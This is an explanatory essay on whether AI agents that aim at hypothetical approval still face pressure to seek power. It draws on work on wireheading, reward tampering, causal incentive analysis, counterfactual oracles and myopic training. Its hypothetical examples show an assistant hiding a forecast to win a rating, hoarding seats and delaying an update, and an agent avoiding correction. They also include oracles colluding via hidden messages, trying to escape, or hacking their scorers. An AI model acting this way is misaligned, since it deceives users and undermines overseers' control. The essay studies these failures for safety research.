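# Can an AI that aims at hypothetical approval still be pushed to seek power in the real world?

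## What it means to aim at hypothetical approval

Under some proposals, an AI system acting on someone's behalf chooses actions by estimating what a judge would approve if asked under certain conditions. The verdict the judge would give is called hypothetical approval. The judge may be a person, an idealised person with more time and knowledge than any real one, or a program that scores behaviour. The judge does not have to review the action itself. Actual approval, by contrast, is a verdict that somebody really gives, and events in the world can change it.

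Suppose a user is asleep before a seven o'clock flight to a job interview in another city that afternoon. At two in the morning a storm cancels the flight, and the airline offers her a seat at nine if she accepts by three. Her AI assistant, which has access to her email and bank account, aims only to do whatever she would approve of if she thought about it for a long time. She will give no such verdict before the offer expires. The assistant can take the seat, look for a train, wake her or do nothing, and her considered view of each option seems to be the same whichever one it picks. The question is whether this leaves the assistant with no motive to gather money, keep itself running or influence her opinions, since those actions might seem unable to change a hypothetical verdict.

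### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend), set out a specific version of the idea in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. In his example, an AI system called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this approval-directed behaviour and contrasts it with goal-directed behaviour, in which a system chooses actions for their results.

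Hugh never has to rate anything himself. In Christiano's words, he "just participates in a hypothetical rating process", and this is much of the scheme's appeal. One Hugh can oversee any number of Arthurs without spending any of his own time on it. The hypothetical Hugh can also take far longer over a decision than would be worthwhile in practice, go through billions of small choices one at a time, and use computers, assistants or hindsight that the real Hugh lacks. Working out what the hypothetical Hugh would say still takes effort on Arthur's part.

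Arthur does only what looks good both to him and to Hugh, so the quality of his actions is limited by whichever of them has the weaker judgment. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh would think good after long thought, and he passes over a brilliant move if Hugh would never see its point.

Christiano sketches several ways to build such an agent. If a system can attach probabilities to sentences in ordinary language, the programmer can have it estimate how Hugh would rate each action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. In a harder case, Arthur has only examples to learn from. Hugh sometimes enters a real rating for a past action, and Arthur learns to predict these ratings. If Arthur is capable enough, he would learn that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh will type in later, which is close to an actual verdict. Christiano holds that Arthur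 would still not try to manipulate these entries, because at each step he takes the action with the highest predicted rating. But Christiano adds that the predictions depend on what Arthur expects himself to do, since Arthur's current actions affect what Hugh does later, and says he would not want to use this version when the stakes are high.

Hugh still has to decide what to base his ratings on, and good ratings of actions carry a lot of information about outcomes. Christiano advises Hugh to rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences. The size of the difference matters too, as an example about a bridge shows. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse under him, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour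 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Suppose instead that Hugh's ratings reflect the stakes, with illustrative values of 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a needless detour, and −100 for driving into a collapse. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

### What someone would want done next

Approval-direction is closely related to two other designs, one that does what the user would do in its place and one that learns what the user is currently trying to do and helps. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano calls all three act-based agents because they serve the user's short-term preferences. He thinks they share a kind of robustness, because a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. A shared drawback is that they have only as much foresight as the user.

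Christiano's chess example shows that preferences can be more or less short-term. A player can have preferences about this move (castling looks best), what it leads to (keeping the bishop), the game (winning it), what winning leads to (respect for the research team), and a whole life. Act-based agents work near the short-term end of this scale, though Christiano admits that he cannot say exactly which difference along it matters.

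How far ahead a preference looks is separate from how much thought is behind it, and the phrase "short-term preferences on reflection" specifies both. It means what someone would want done next if she had a long time to think about it. The user in the example, woken at two, might mumble that the assistant should take whatever is cheapest. After an hour with the timetable, she would see that the cheapest connection lands too late and would want the nine o'clock seat. Both preferences are about the next step, but only the second is a preference on reflection.

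"Short-term" can mislead here, because someone who thinks for long about what to do next will rank the options largely by where they lead, not by immediate pleasure. Short-term preferences can also be ambitious. A user might well want, on reflection, an assistant that makes money for her and leaves her in control of it. The more reflection the designer allows the judge, the further ahead the judge can see, which improves the advice but weakens whatever protection came from the user's limited foresight.

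### Instrumental convergence

Many writers expect advanced AI systems in general to have the motives that seem to be missing in the sleeping-user case. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His stock example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) supposes that the robot has a utility function, a rule that attaches a number to each outcome, which rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so if it maximises expected utility, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and its utility function gives it no reason to avoid harming them. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so it also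 has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the general claim as the instrumental convergence thesis. Under this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as survival, resources and keeping their goals intact, because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. An instrumental pressure is a reason to do something in the world because it serves the agent's aim, not for its own sake.

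An agent can be under pressure to seek power without giving in to it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that some means would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue those means. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He argues that the leading arguments fail to show that AI agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. With Arthur, the doubt arises earlier, because it is unclear whether he is under any pressure to seek power at all.

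The standard arguments that AI would seek power all start from an agent that cares how things turn out. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. Bostrom's case for self-preservation begins with a final goal that "extends some way into the future", which an agent can help achieve if it still exists. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, builds the assumption into his mathematics. His agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, and utility attaches only to the outcomes at the tips. A choice is worth exactly as much as the best gamble over outcomes that it leaves available. Under this assumption, Tarsney proves that power is a convergent goal under several definitions of power, but he warns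 that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its final goals.

Arthur does not obviously fit this picture. He ranks acts by the rating Hugh would give them, and people disagree about whether convergence extends to agents that judge acts this way.

### Four aims that sound alike

"Doing what the user would approve" can describe at least two different aims, and two others are easy to confuse with them. Let $a$ be an act, $w$ the world that follows from it, and $\mathbb{E}$ the agent's expectation given its beliefs.

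1. **A good world.** The agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[V(w)\mid a]$, where $V$ measures how good a world is, whatever anyone thinks of it.
2. **A high rating actually issued.** The agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[R\mid a]$, where $R$ is the number that really ends up on record.
3. **The act a judge would rate highest.** The agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[J(a)]$, where $J(a)$ is the judge's hypothetical verdict on the act.
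4. **The world a judge would rate highest.** The agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[J(w)\mid a]$, where the same judge considers the whole world that results.

The bar before $a$ means that the act is treated as a cause, and the agent predicts what will follow from doing it. In $\mathbb{E}[J(a)]$, which has no bar, $a$ is the act being judged, and the expectation is taken only over the agent's uncertainty about what the judge would say.

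Arthur aims to take the best-rated action. The chess robot's aim has the same form as aiming for a good world, but with games won in place of goodness. Omohundro also describes a robot that aims at a recorded number. If its goal is to maximize its internal register of games won, it can increment the register without playing chess. A reward-seeker is a trained model whose final aim is to be scored well by the process that trains it. It may care about the recorded score or about the score the grader would give. In the Arbital essay, Christiano sees a practical obstacle to judging whole worlds, because the judge would have to be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe.

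On most nights all four aims would lead the assistant to buy the obvious ticket. To see how the aims differ, suppose that its weather model predicts fog that would ground the nine o'clock flight as well, and that the user would not trust a forecast she cannot check, even after hours of thought.

Suppose an assistant is arranging travel for a stranded passenger. If it aims at a good world, it buys her one seat on an early train, sets her alarm for five, and leaves the remaining seats to other stranded passengers. If it aims at a high rating that she actually gives, it tries to please her at the moment she gives it. Her phone will ask for the rating at breakfast, before the fog comes in, so the assistant books the nine o'clock seat with an upgrade and doesn't mention the forecast. If it aims at the act she would rate highest, it also books the nine o'clock seat, but it tells her the forecast,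 because on reflection she would think badly of an assistant that hid it.

The assistant that aims at the world she would rate highest has more to do. In that world she reaches the interview and gets the job, so the assistant has a reason to do anything that makes this more likely. It holds seats on the train and the plane and reserves a hire car, even though other people might need them. It also puts off a software update that would take it offline at four, in case the plan needs changing. The good-world assistant could have the same reason to put off the update, since its aim also depends on how the morning goes. But here the reason comes from a verdict that nobody will issue, which is just as hypothetical as the one Arthur goes by.

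### The argument to be tested

The tempting inference from the opening case can now go into steps:

1. The verdict the agent aims at is hypothetical. It is what the judge would say under stated conditions, whether or not anyone asks.
2. Nothing the agent does in the world changes what the judge would say under those conditions.
3. So the agent gains nothing by acting on the world to secure the verdict, and it has no instrumental reason to gather resources, resist shutdown or manipulate people.

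The two premises don't establish the conclusion. They show at most that the standard is fixed, and meeting a fixed standard can still require a great deal. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It can't change the digits, but finding them takes computing power, so in many situations it would still have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself. Whether an agent with a fixed standard would be free of instrumental pressure depends on the answers to three separate questions.

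The agent can change the rating the user enters, but it seems unable to change what she would have said under conditions set in advance. A design can easily shift from aiming at this hypothetical approval to aiming at actual ratings, as the version of Arthur that learns from Hugh's later entries shows.

The verdict may depend on real outcomes even when the agent has no way to tamper with it. If Hugh follows Christiano's advice, he rates acts by the consequences he expects, so he might rate an act higher because he expects it to leave the user richer or the assistant still running at dawn.

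An agent that aims at hypothetical approval may have a reason to act on the world, because it has only an estimate of the user's considered view, and more data or computing power might improve that estimate. Christiano saw a version of this difficulty in his own scheme, in which an agent, Arthur, takes the actions that his overseer, Hugh, would rate highly. Arthur might run a calculation because it will help him predict Hugh, which would make him goal-directed internally. In his Arbital essay, Christiano replied that approval could govern the internal steps too, so that Arthur runs the calculation only because Hugh would rate running it highly. He did not claim to have shown that this can work. He thought the most important question left to follow up was probably whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour internally.

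## Why a verdict the agent cannot change removes one kind of pressure

Hypothetical approval offers the most protection against manipulation of ratings. An agent that aims at ratings people really give can raise them by manipulating the people who give them. This is why the assistant that aims at its user's breakfast rating hides the fog forecast. A more capable assistant could also flatter her for weeks, make her afraid to give a low score, or take over her phone and enter the rating itself. All of these raise $\mathbb{E}[R\mid a]$, the expected recorded rating, just as finding her a good flight does.

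In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski points out two problems with penalising each trick as it comes to light: nobody can list all the tricks in advance, and the agent keeps getting smarter while the mechanism that scores it stays the same. He thinks changing what the agent maximises can make a whole family of such fixes unnecessary, though he expects new problems at a higher level.

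### Judging a plan by the present evaluator

Demski describes two changes of this kind. The first solves what he calls the easy problem of wireheading. Wireheading means getting reward by taking over its source instead of doing the task. Suppose a scoring program supplies the agent's reward. Let $p$ be a plan and $w$ the world it leads to. Let $U_0$ be the scoring program when the agent chooses a plan, and $U_w$ the program in world $w$, after the agent has had a chance to alter it.

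An ordinary reward-maximiser picks the plan with the highest $\mathbb{E}[U_w(w)\mid p]$. It predicts what the program will output, so it gains by rewriting the program. An agent with the first change maximises $\mathbb{E}[U_0(w)\mid p]$ instead. It runs its present program on the futures it is considering, so the output of a rewritten program doesn't affect its choice. Demski calls this an observation-utility agent, a name that goes back to Daniel Dewey's 2011 work.

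The first change is not enough if the aim is to satisfy a person. An obvious way to define "how much the user likes it" is the rating the user gives in the resulting world, $H_w(w)$, which makes the agent's program $U_0(w)=H_w(w)$. The agent has no reason to rewrite this program, but it can still raise its score by changing the user's opinion. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading, and he presents Christiano's approval-directed agents as a parallel solution. Such an agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[H_0(p)]$, where $H_0(p)$ is the rating that the user, as she is now, would give the plan itself.

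The agent could respond to the cancelled flight by booking the nine o'clock seat. Or it could do nothing about the flight and make the judge approve of every outcome, by rewriting the judge if it is a program or persuading her if the judge is the user. In this example, both plans are certain to succeed. The unaltered judge gives 0.8 to a world in which the user reaches the interview and 0.1 to one in which she misses it, while an altered judge gives 1 to any world.

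| What the agent maximises | Book the seat | Make the judge love everything |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{E}[U_w(w)\mid p]$: the program as the plan leaves it | 0.8 | 1 |
| $\mathbb{E}[U_0(w)\mid p]$: the present program | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| $\mathbb{E}[H_w(w)\mid p]$: the user as the plan leaves her | 0.8 | 1 |
| $\mathbb{E}[H_0(p)]$: the present user, judging the plan | 0.8 | 0 |

The 0 in the last row has two causes. The user's enthusiasm after being persuaded no longer counts, so the plan loses its 1. The present user also dislikes the idea of an assistant that tries to change her opinions, so she rates the plan below the 0.1 she would give for merely missing the interview. Only the first effect comes from the formula. If she wanted help getting over her hatred of early trains, she might rate some persuasion quite highly, and the agent would then go ahead with it. Steven Byrnes, another alignment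 researcher, compares the arrangement to a person who won't trick an idol into admiring him, because the idol he imagines now would be appalled.

Demski sees two difficulties with approval-direction. The designer has to trust a learned model of the human's evaluations, and an agent that doesn't plan ahead has to compete with agents that do.

### A judge the agent would rather keep

The first change has a side effect, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, found by working it out in detail. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who met the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. An ordinary agent at time $k$ maximises

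$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at that time. Schmidhuber's agent replaces $\Theta_t$ with $\Theta_k$, so the function in force when it chooses scores every later state.

In their example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks. Walking over the user's square corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for rocks and the reward for diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function leaves those two squares alone. If it also foresees that its later self will follow whatever function is then in force, it still has no reason to corrupt the function, but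 it avoids the user to protect the mistaken one, because a corrected successor would stop collecting rocks.

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later choices, even though this is false. Such an agent neither switches the rewards nor avoids the user. The result holds if the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions, and if the reward for a state doesn't depend on which function is in force. The first condition fails if other parties can read the function, since the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The remedy also has a drawback: an agent that ignores future corrections may end up unable to achieve the corrected goal.

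The same difficulty can arise with a human judge. An assistant that ranks whole worlds by its user's present views might have a reason to stop her from giving its successor new instructions. Arthur ranks acts instead, so he would block new instructions only if Hugh, as he is now, would approve of blocking them.

### The causal-path test

Drawing the causes in a situation as a diagram lets us check for these pressures without knowing how the agent works inside. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results, so she has a reason to use the decision to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but she can't control who falls ill. An agent has a reason to control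 something only if controlling it is both useful and possible. A chess program would benefit greatly if its opponent resigned immediately, but it has no reason to pursue a resignation that none of its moves can bring about.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this precise for a single decision $D$. Let $X$ be some feature of the world and $\mathcal{U}$ the agent's total utility. Imagine that $X$ takes the value it would have had under a different decision $d$, while everything else still follows from the decision the agent really makes, and call the resulting utility $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, however it achieves its best expected result, some $d$ gives

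$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}]\neq\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}],$$

where both expectations take account of what the agent knows when it decides. The difference measures what the agent gains or loses through $X$ alone. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path

$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to \mathcal{U}.$$

With an actual judge, the assistant's message about the flight affects the user's mood at breakfast, her mood affects the rating she enters, and the rating is the assistant's utility. Her mood lies on the path from the message to the utility, so the assistant may have a reason to control it.

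Now let the utility be the verdict that her two-in-the-morning self would give on the assistant's act. The act and her views at two both have arrows into this verdict. The assistant can't affect her views at two, because they came before the act. It can affect her mood at breakfast, but that mood has no arrow into the verdict. Neither lies on a path from the decision to the utility, so the assistant has no instrumental reason to control either one. More lenient views at two might have led to a higher rating, but the assistant can't bring them about, as with the chess opponent's resignation.

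The protection depends on the date from which the definition takes the judge's starting views. Suppose the designer defines the verdict as what the user would say after long reflection that starts from her views at breakfast. The approval is still hypothetical, because nobody will ever conduct this reflection. But the assistant can again influence the verdict by shaping her views before breakfast. The argument's second premise, that nothing the agent does changes what the judge would say, is therefore true only when the agent cannot influence the judge's starting views.

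Everitt and colleagues apply the same repair to a recommendation system. If the system earns reward for real clicks, the posts it shows can change the user's opinions, which in turn affect what she clicks. It may then show posts that stir up strong emotions, because a more emotional user may be easier to predict. The designer can instead reward the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system still has a reason to pick posts she would like, but no reason to change her. This works only if the model correctly predicts what the original user would click, for instance because it has learned how many clicks each post would get if offered alone.

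The test rules out the incentive when the path is missing, but when the path is present, it shows only that there could be one. It also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it depends on having drawn the arrows correctly. It doesn't rule out side effects either. A system rewarded for predicted clicks might still polarise its users by accident, because it has no reason either to change them or to avoid changing them.

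*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to why an agent chose its policy, whereas a control incentive depends on what the agent could gain or lose under an optimal policy. An agent can have a control incentive over an outcome, or cause it intentionally, only if the outcome lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility.

### The counterfactual oracle

A design by AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses real scores but still stops the AI from raising its score by influencing the people who read its answers. The design applies to oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can steer events through how people act on its answers. For example, a forecast that a company's shares will fall to zero might come true because it scares off investors and customers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worse case, in which at least one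 possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and release would bring it the highest reward it can get.

The operators ask the oracle about some quantity $F$, such as a share price three months from now, and it gives an answer $o$. Usually they then shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards read the answer. Occasionally, at random, a mechanism erases the answer before anyone sees it. An automated system then waits for the true value of $F$ and scores the answer against it. If $E$ is the erasure event, $I_E$ is 1 when erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is the scoring rule, the oracle maximises

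$$\mathbb{E}[I_E\,S(F,o)] = P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o)\mid E].$$

The rule $S$ has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that an oracle gets the highest expected score by answering with the expected value of $F$. The squared error with a minus sign is a common choice, and its expected value splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-(F-o)^2\mid E] = -\mathrm{Var}(F\mid E) - \big(\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]-o\big)^2.$$

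When the mechanism erases the answer, nobody reads $o$, so $o$ has no effect on how $F$ turns out. The oracle therefore can't change the variance. It can only shrink the second term, by answering $o=\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, its honest expectation for a world in which nobody sees the answer. Manipulating readers gains it nothing, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer, whatever they then do.

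Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, a published prediction of 6 led to a profit of $0.7\times 6+0.6\times 6=7.8$. The network learned only from cases where nobody saw the prediction, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published predictions stayed above zero because it was still predicting the profits companies would have made if nobody had read them.

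The same arithmetic shows the problem this design avoids. An oracle scored on its published predictions could predict a profit of 10.5 for this company and be exactly right, because $0.7\times 6+0.6\times 10.5=10.5$, but the forecast itself would have produced 6.3 of that profit.

With this protection, the oracle's answers describe a world slightly different from the real one. The difference is welcome for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead them to prevent what the oracle predicts. It also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to erase a real one. Some questions also require work when the answer is erased. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone has to test it even when nobody has seen the oracle's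 answer, because otherwise there is no result to score the answer against.

In machine-learning terms, the design is a way of choosing training examples, as *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains. Christiano proposed a similar design for human oversight in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. After the system has acted, people pick a random sample of its cases, label them, and train the system on them. Any case may be picked, so the system can't behave well only on the training cases unless it can guess which they are.

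### Where the oracle's protection can fail

The derivation assumes that the chance of erasure doesn't depend on the answer. If it does, the oracle maximises

$$P(E\mid o)\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o)\mid E,o],$$

and the erasure mechanism becomes something worth controlling. Which way the oracle would push depends on the scoring rule. Under $-(F-o)^2$ no score is ever better than the zero that an unerased answer earns, so the oracle would try to prevent erasure. Under $2Fo-o^2$, which differs only by the term $F^2$ and rewards the same honest answer, the expected score is usually positive and the oracle would try to bring erasure about. Predicting the mechanism is dangerous too. An oracle that knew people would read a particular answer could write anything at all in it without losing reward.

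The oracle might also attack the automated scorer. In the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one commenter objects that the design only replaces people the oracle might manipulate with a machine it might hack, and that people can't check for signs of an attack because the design doesn't let them see the answers. Another suggests keeping the scorer simple enough to be safe, for example by having it measure only the distance between the answer and data collected separately. This helps, but the protection then depends on the scorer's security as well as the oracle's incentives.

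Commenters in the same discussion also worry that the oracle might care about more than the current question. If it cares how well later copies of itself score, it may have a reason to escape even in an episode that earns it nothing. They suggest an oracle that cares only about its reward for the current question, though one of them thinks this may be hard to ensure. Some also worry that an oracle still learning by trial and error might produce a dangerous message by chance, and in most episodes people would read it. Others reply that this is very unlikely, since nothing in the training favours such a message.

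A second oracle can defeat the design even if both are honest. Suppose that when the first oracle's answer is erased, the operators ask another oracle the same question and read its answer. The first oracle then does best by forecasting a world in which people act on the second oracle's forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking the question again.

Deliberate coordination is worse. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong imagines two oracles that each hide, in the last digits of an answer, the design for a hostile AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. Suppose each answer has an independent 1% chance of being erased. When the first oracle's answer is erased, there is still a 99% chance that people read the second's. If they then build the AI it describes, that AI rewards the first oracle in an episode where its reward counts.

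Each oracle gains only from the message the other one hides. An oracle that considers just the effects of its own answer would therefore leave the message out. But if it expects a similar oracle in the same position to choose as it does, it has a reason to include the message. The causal-path test can miss this pressure because the two choices are linked by similar reasoning, and neither causes the other. Armstrong thinks that whether such oracles would conspire depends on how they make decisions, what their incentives are and how the operators set them up.

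### What the verdict is about

When the counterfactual oracle works as intended, it can't alter the scoring rule, and in the episodes that count it can't affect the quantity it is predicting. These protections are separate. Suppose an oracle with the same scoring rule could also trade shares while it waited for its score. It could predict that a company will make no profit, then ruin the company through its trades. The scorer would correctly score the prediction as accurate. The trades would have changed $F$, which determines the score, without changing the rule $S$.

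The assistant that aims at the world its user would rate highest is in the same position. It maximises $\mathbb{E}[J(w)\mid a]$. Because $J$ is fixed at two in the morning, the assistant cannot change how she would rate any given world, but it can still change which world she would be rating. The extra seats, the hire car and the postponed software update all lie on the path from its act to $J(w)$. An agent that maximises $\mathbb{E}[J(a)]$ has no such path through the world, although a judge who forecasts consequences may still rate the act of reserving all those seats highest.

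If the agent cannot influence the judge, it is under no pressure to change the verdict on a given act or world. But if the verdict depends on what happens in the world, the agent is under as much pressure as before to change what happens.

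## How a judge who looks at consequences brings the pressure back

Arthur ranks acts by Hugh's ratings, but Christiano advises Hugh to base those ratings on the consequences he expects. The sleeping user would also judge by consequences. When the assistant accepts the nine o'clock seat at half past two in the morning, she gains nothing at that moment, but she would rate the act highly because it gets her to the interview that afternoon. An assistant that follows her ratings therefore works towards the interview and whatever she thinks will help her get there.

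In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, used this point to argue against myopic training, which reinforces each action using only the feedback on that action and ignores later rewards. Several of his colleagues hoped that agents trained this way would not form dangerous long-term plans. Ngo replied that feedback good enough to teach such an agent anything useful must already include a forecast of the action's long-term results. An agent that follows the forecast can then behave just like one that pursues the results.

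### Every approval function has a matching reward

Ngo's argument uses the reinforcement learning framework, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$. Suppose for simplicity that $s$ and $a$ determine $s'$. A discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward one step away counts for 90% of an immediate one, and a reward two steps away for 81%.

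The optimal value function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent gets if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ ranges over the actions available in the next state. If the action ends the task, the last term is zero.

Now let $M(s,a)$ be an approval function, the rating a judge gives to action $a$ in state $s$ without waiting to see what follows. Myopic training teaches the agent to take the action with the highest $M(s,a)$. Ngo observed that for any $M$ whatever, we can define a reward

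$$R(s,a)=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a').$$

Moving the last term to the other side gives the equation for $Q^*$, with $M$ in place of $Q^*$. If the ratings are bounded, only one function solves that equation, so $M$ is the optimal value function of $R$. An agent that maximises $M$ one step at a time therefore prefers the same actions as an agent that maximises $R$ over the whole future.

### Berries and a neighbour's field

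An example with invented numbers shows how the matching works for the berry-collecting agent that kept coming up in the discussion under Ngo's post. The agent can either pick the berries in front of it, which yields 3 and ends the task, or seize a neighbour's field, which yields nothing now but lets it harvest 10 at the next step. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9.

A judge who cares only about berries and forecasts them correctly rates picking at 3 and seizing the field at $0+0.9\times10=9$. An agent that considers only the current rating therefore seizes the field. The agent itself gives no weight to the later harvest, but the judge's rating already includes it.

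Suppose the judge also objects to the seizure and subtracts 20 from its score. Seizing then scores $9-20=-11$, so the agent picks the berries. The matching reward for seizing is $-11-0.9\times10=-20$.

| Action | Berries now | Rating by forecast berries | Matching reward | Rating with 20 off for the seizure | Matching reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the berries | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Seize the field | 0 | 9 | 0 | −11 | −20 |
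| Harvest the field | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For the judge who only forecasts berries, the matching reward is the number of berries at each step. For the judge who objects, the matching reward also includes a penalty of 20 for seizing the field, but having the field is worth as much as before.

Suppose the neighbour would also lend the field to anyone who asked. Borrowing it yields nothing now and leads to the same harvest, so the judge who objects to theft rates borrowing at 9, and the matching reward is 0. If the state doesn't include how the agent got the field, borrowing and seizing lead to the same state. A reward that depended only on the resulting state therefore couldn't be 0 for borrowing and −20 for seizing.

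Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has studied power-seeking, pointed out this limit in comments on the post. Ngo's matching always works if rewards can depend on acts, but it can fail if they depend only on states. This weakens the link to instrumental convergence, because the usual arguments for convergence start from an agent that cares about outcomes. An agent whose judge abhors theft maximises a reward, but those arguments may not cover that kind of reward. Still, this judge's agent would borrow the field. The judge's objection to theft changes how the agent gets land, but the forecast of ten berries still gives the agent a reason to get it.

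### What the matching leaves out

The equivalence holds only if the agent cannot influence its own training. Suppose the berry agent could reach a switch that sets all later rewards to 1,000. An agent trained on long-run reward would have a strong reason to go to the switch. A myopically trained agent might learn that pressing the switch brings reward when it happens to be standing nearby, but it would have no systematic reason to go there. In this case, myopic training does give the protection of a verdict the agent can't change.

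Ngo accepted this difference but doubted that it matters much in practice. He argued that even basic precautions would make the training code hard to change, so an agent would be very unlikely to change it by accident. An agent that did change it would probably have intended to, so he thought the aim was to stop such intentions from forming. He called this reasoning very speculative.

Training on long-run reward also gives the agent a harder task, because it has to find out which of its earlier actions led to a good result. A judge who rates each action has already worked this out. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, therefore saw no point in turning good approval ratings into rewards. Ngo agreed that if the conversion were purely formal, myopic training would do better.

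### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

"Myopic" can describe how people train an agent or how the agent thinks. Training is myopic if the feedback for an action leaves out later rewards. Ngo calls an agent's thinking myopic if the agent does not choose its actions for their long-term consequences. Christiano describes Arthur's thinking, since he specifies how Arthur picks an action but not what training produced him.

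Ngo argued that myopic training gives little reason to expect myopic thinking. If the judge's ratings equal $Q^*$, an agent scores well by estimating $Q^*$, and a good way to do that is to work out which states an action leads to and how good they are. The berry agent can predict the judge's rating of 9 only if it knows, in some form, that a field produces a harvest. Training can therefore favour an agent that plans far ahead, even though no later reward reinforces an earlier action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares this with language models, which learn to predict the next fragment of text and still produce coherent paragraphs.

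Shah and Abram Demski agreed that myopic training probably doesn't lead to myopic thinking. Evan Hubinger, another researcher in the discussion, cared more about the thinking, which he saw as a defence against models that only pretend to share their designers' aims. He thought it might come from imitation, where training penalises the difference between the model's answer and the one the judge would have given. The judge may think hard about the consequences of its own answer, but it never evaluates the consequences of the model's.

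Ngo called this a reasonable exception to his argument about manipulating the judge, though he didn't expect imitation to keep up with other methods. One participant also objected that, if the judge is pursuing some goal, a model that tries to match the judge may give the same answers in training as one that has adopted the judge's goal, and that it wasn't clear why training would favour the first.

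### How much harm a small mistake does

Shah accepted much of Ngo's case, including that rating acts is a serious handicap for a human judge, who has to work out consequences that the agent would otherwise discover for itself. But he defended approval, arguing that a slightly wrong reward can make a catastrophe the best option, while slightly wrong approval is unlikely to. Most simple rewards give an agent reason to seek resources and survival, but approval almost never does unless the judge thinks that seeking them is the right thing to do.

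Shah's example was a boat in a racing game that learned from an automated reward to go in circles. A person rating each move would not have approved of the circling. He admitted that a person assigning rewards would probably have stopped it too, so the example supports a more modest claim, that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards.

Ngo answered with the example of a judge who approves of actions to the extent that they are likely to bring in more berries. This standard is about as simple as approval can get, and if the judge forecasts correctly, an agent trained on it learns to seek whatever helps bring in berries. In Ngo's view, it doesn't help that most possible approval functions are safe if none of the safe ones would train an agent to do what people want.

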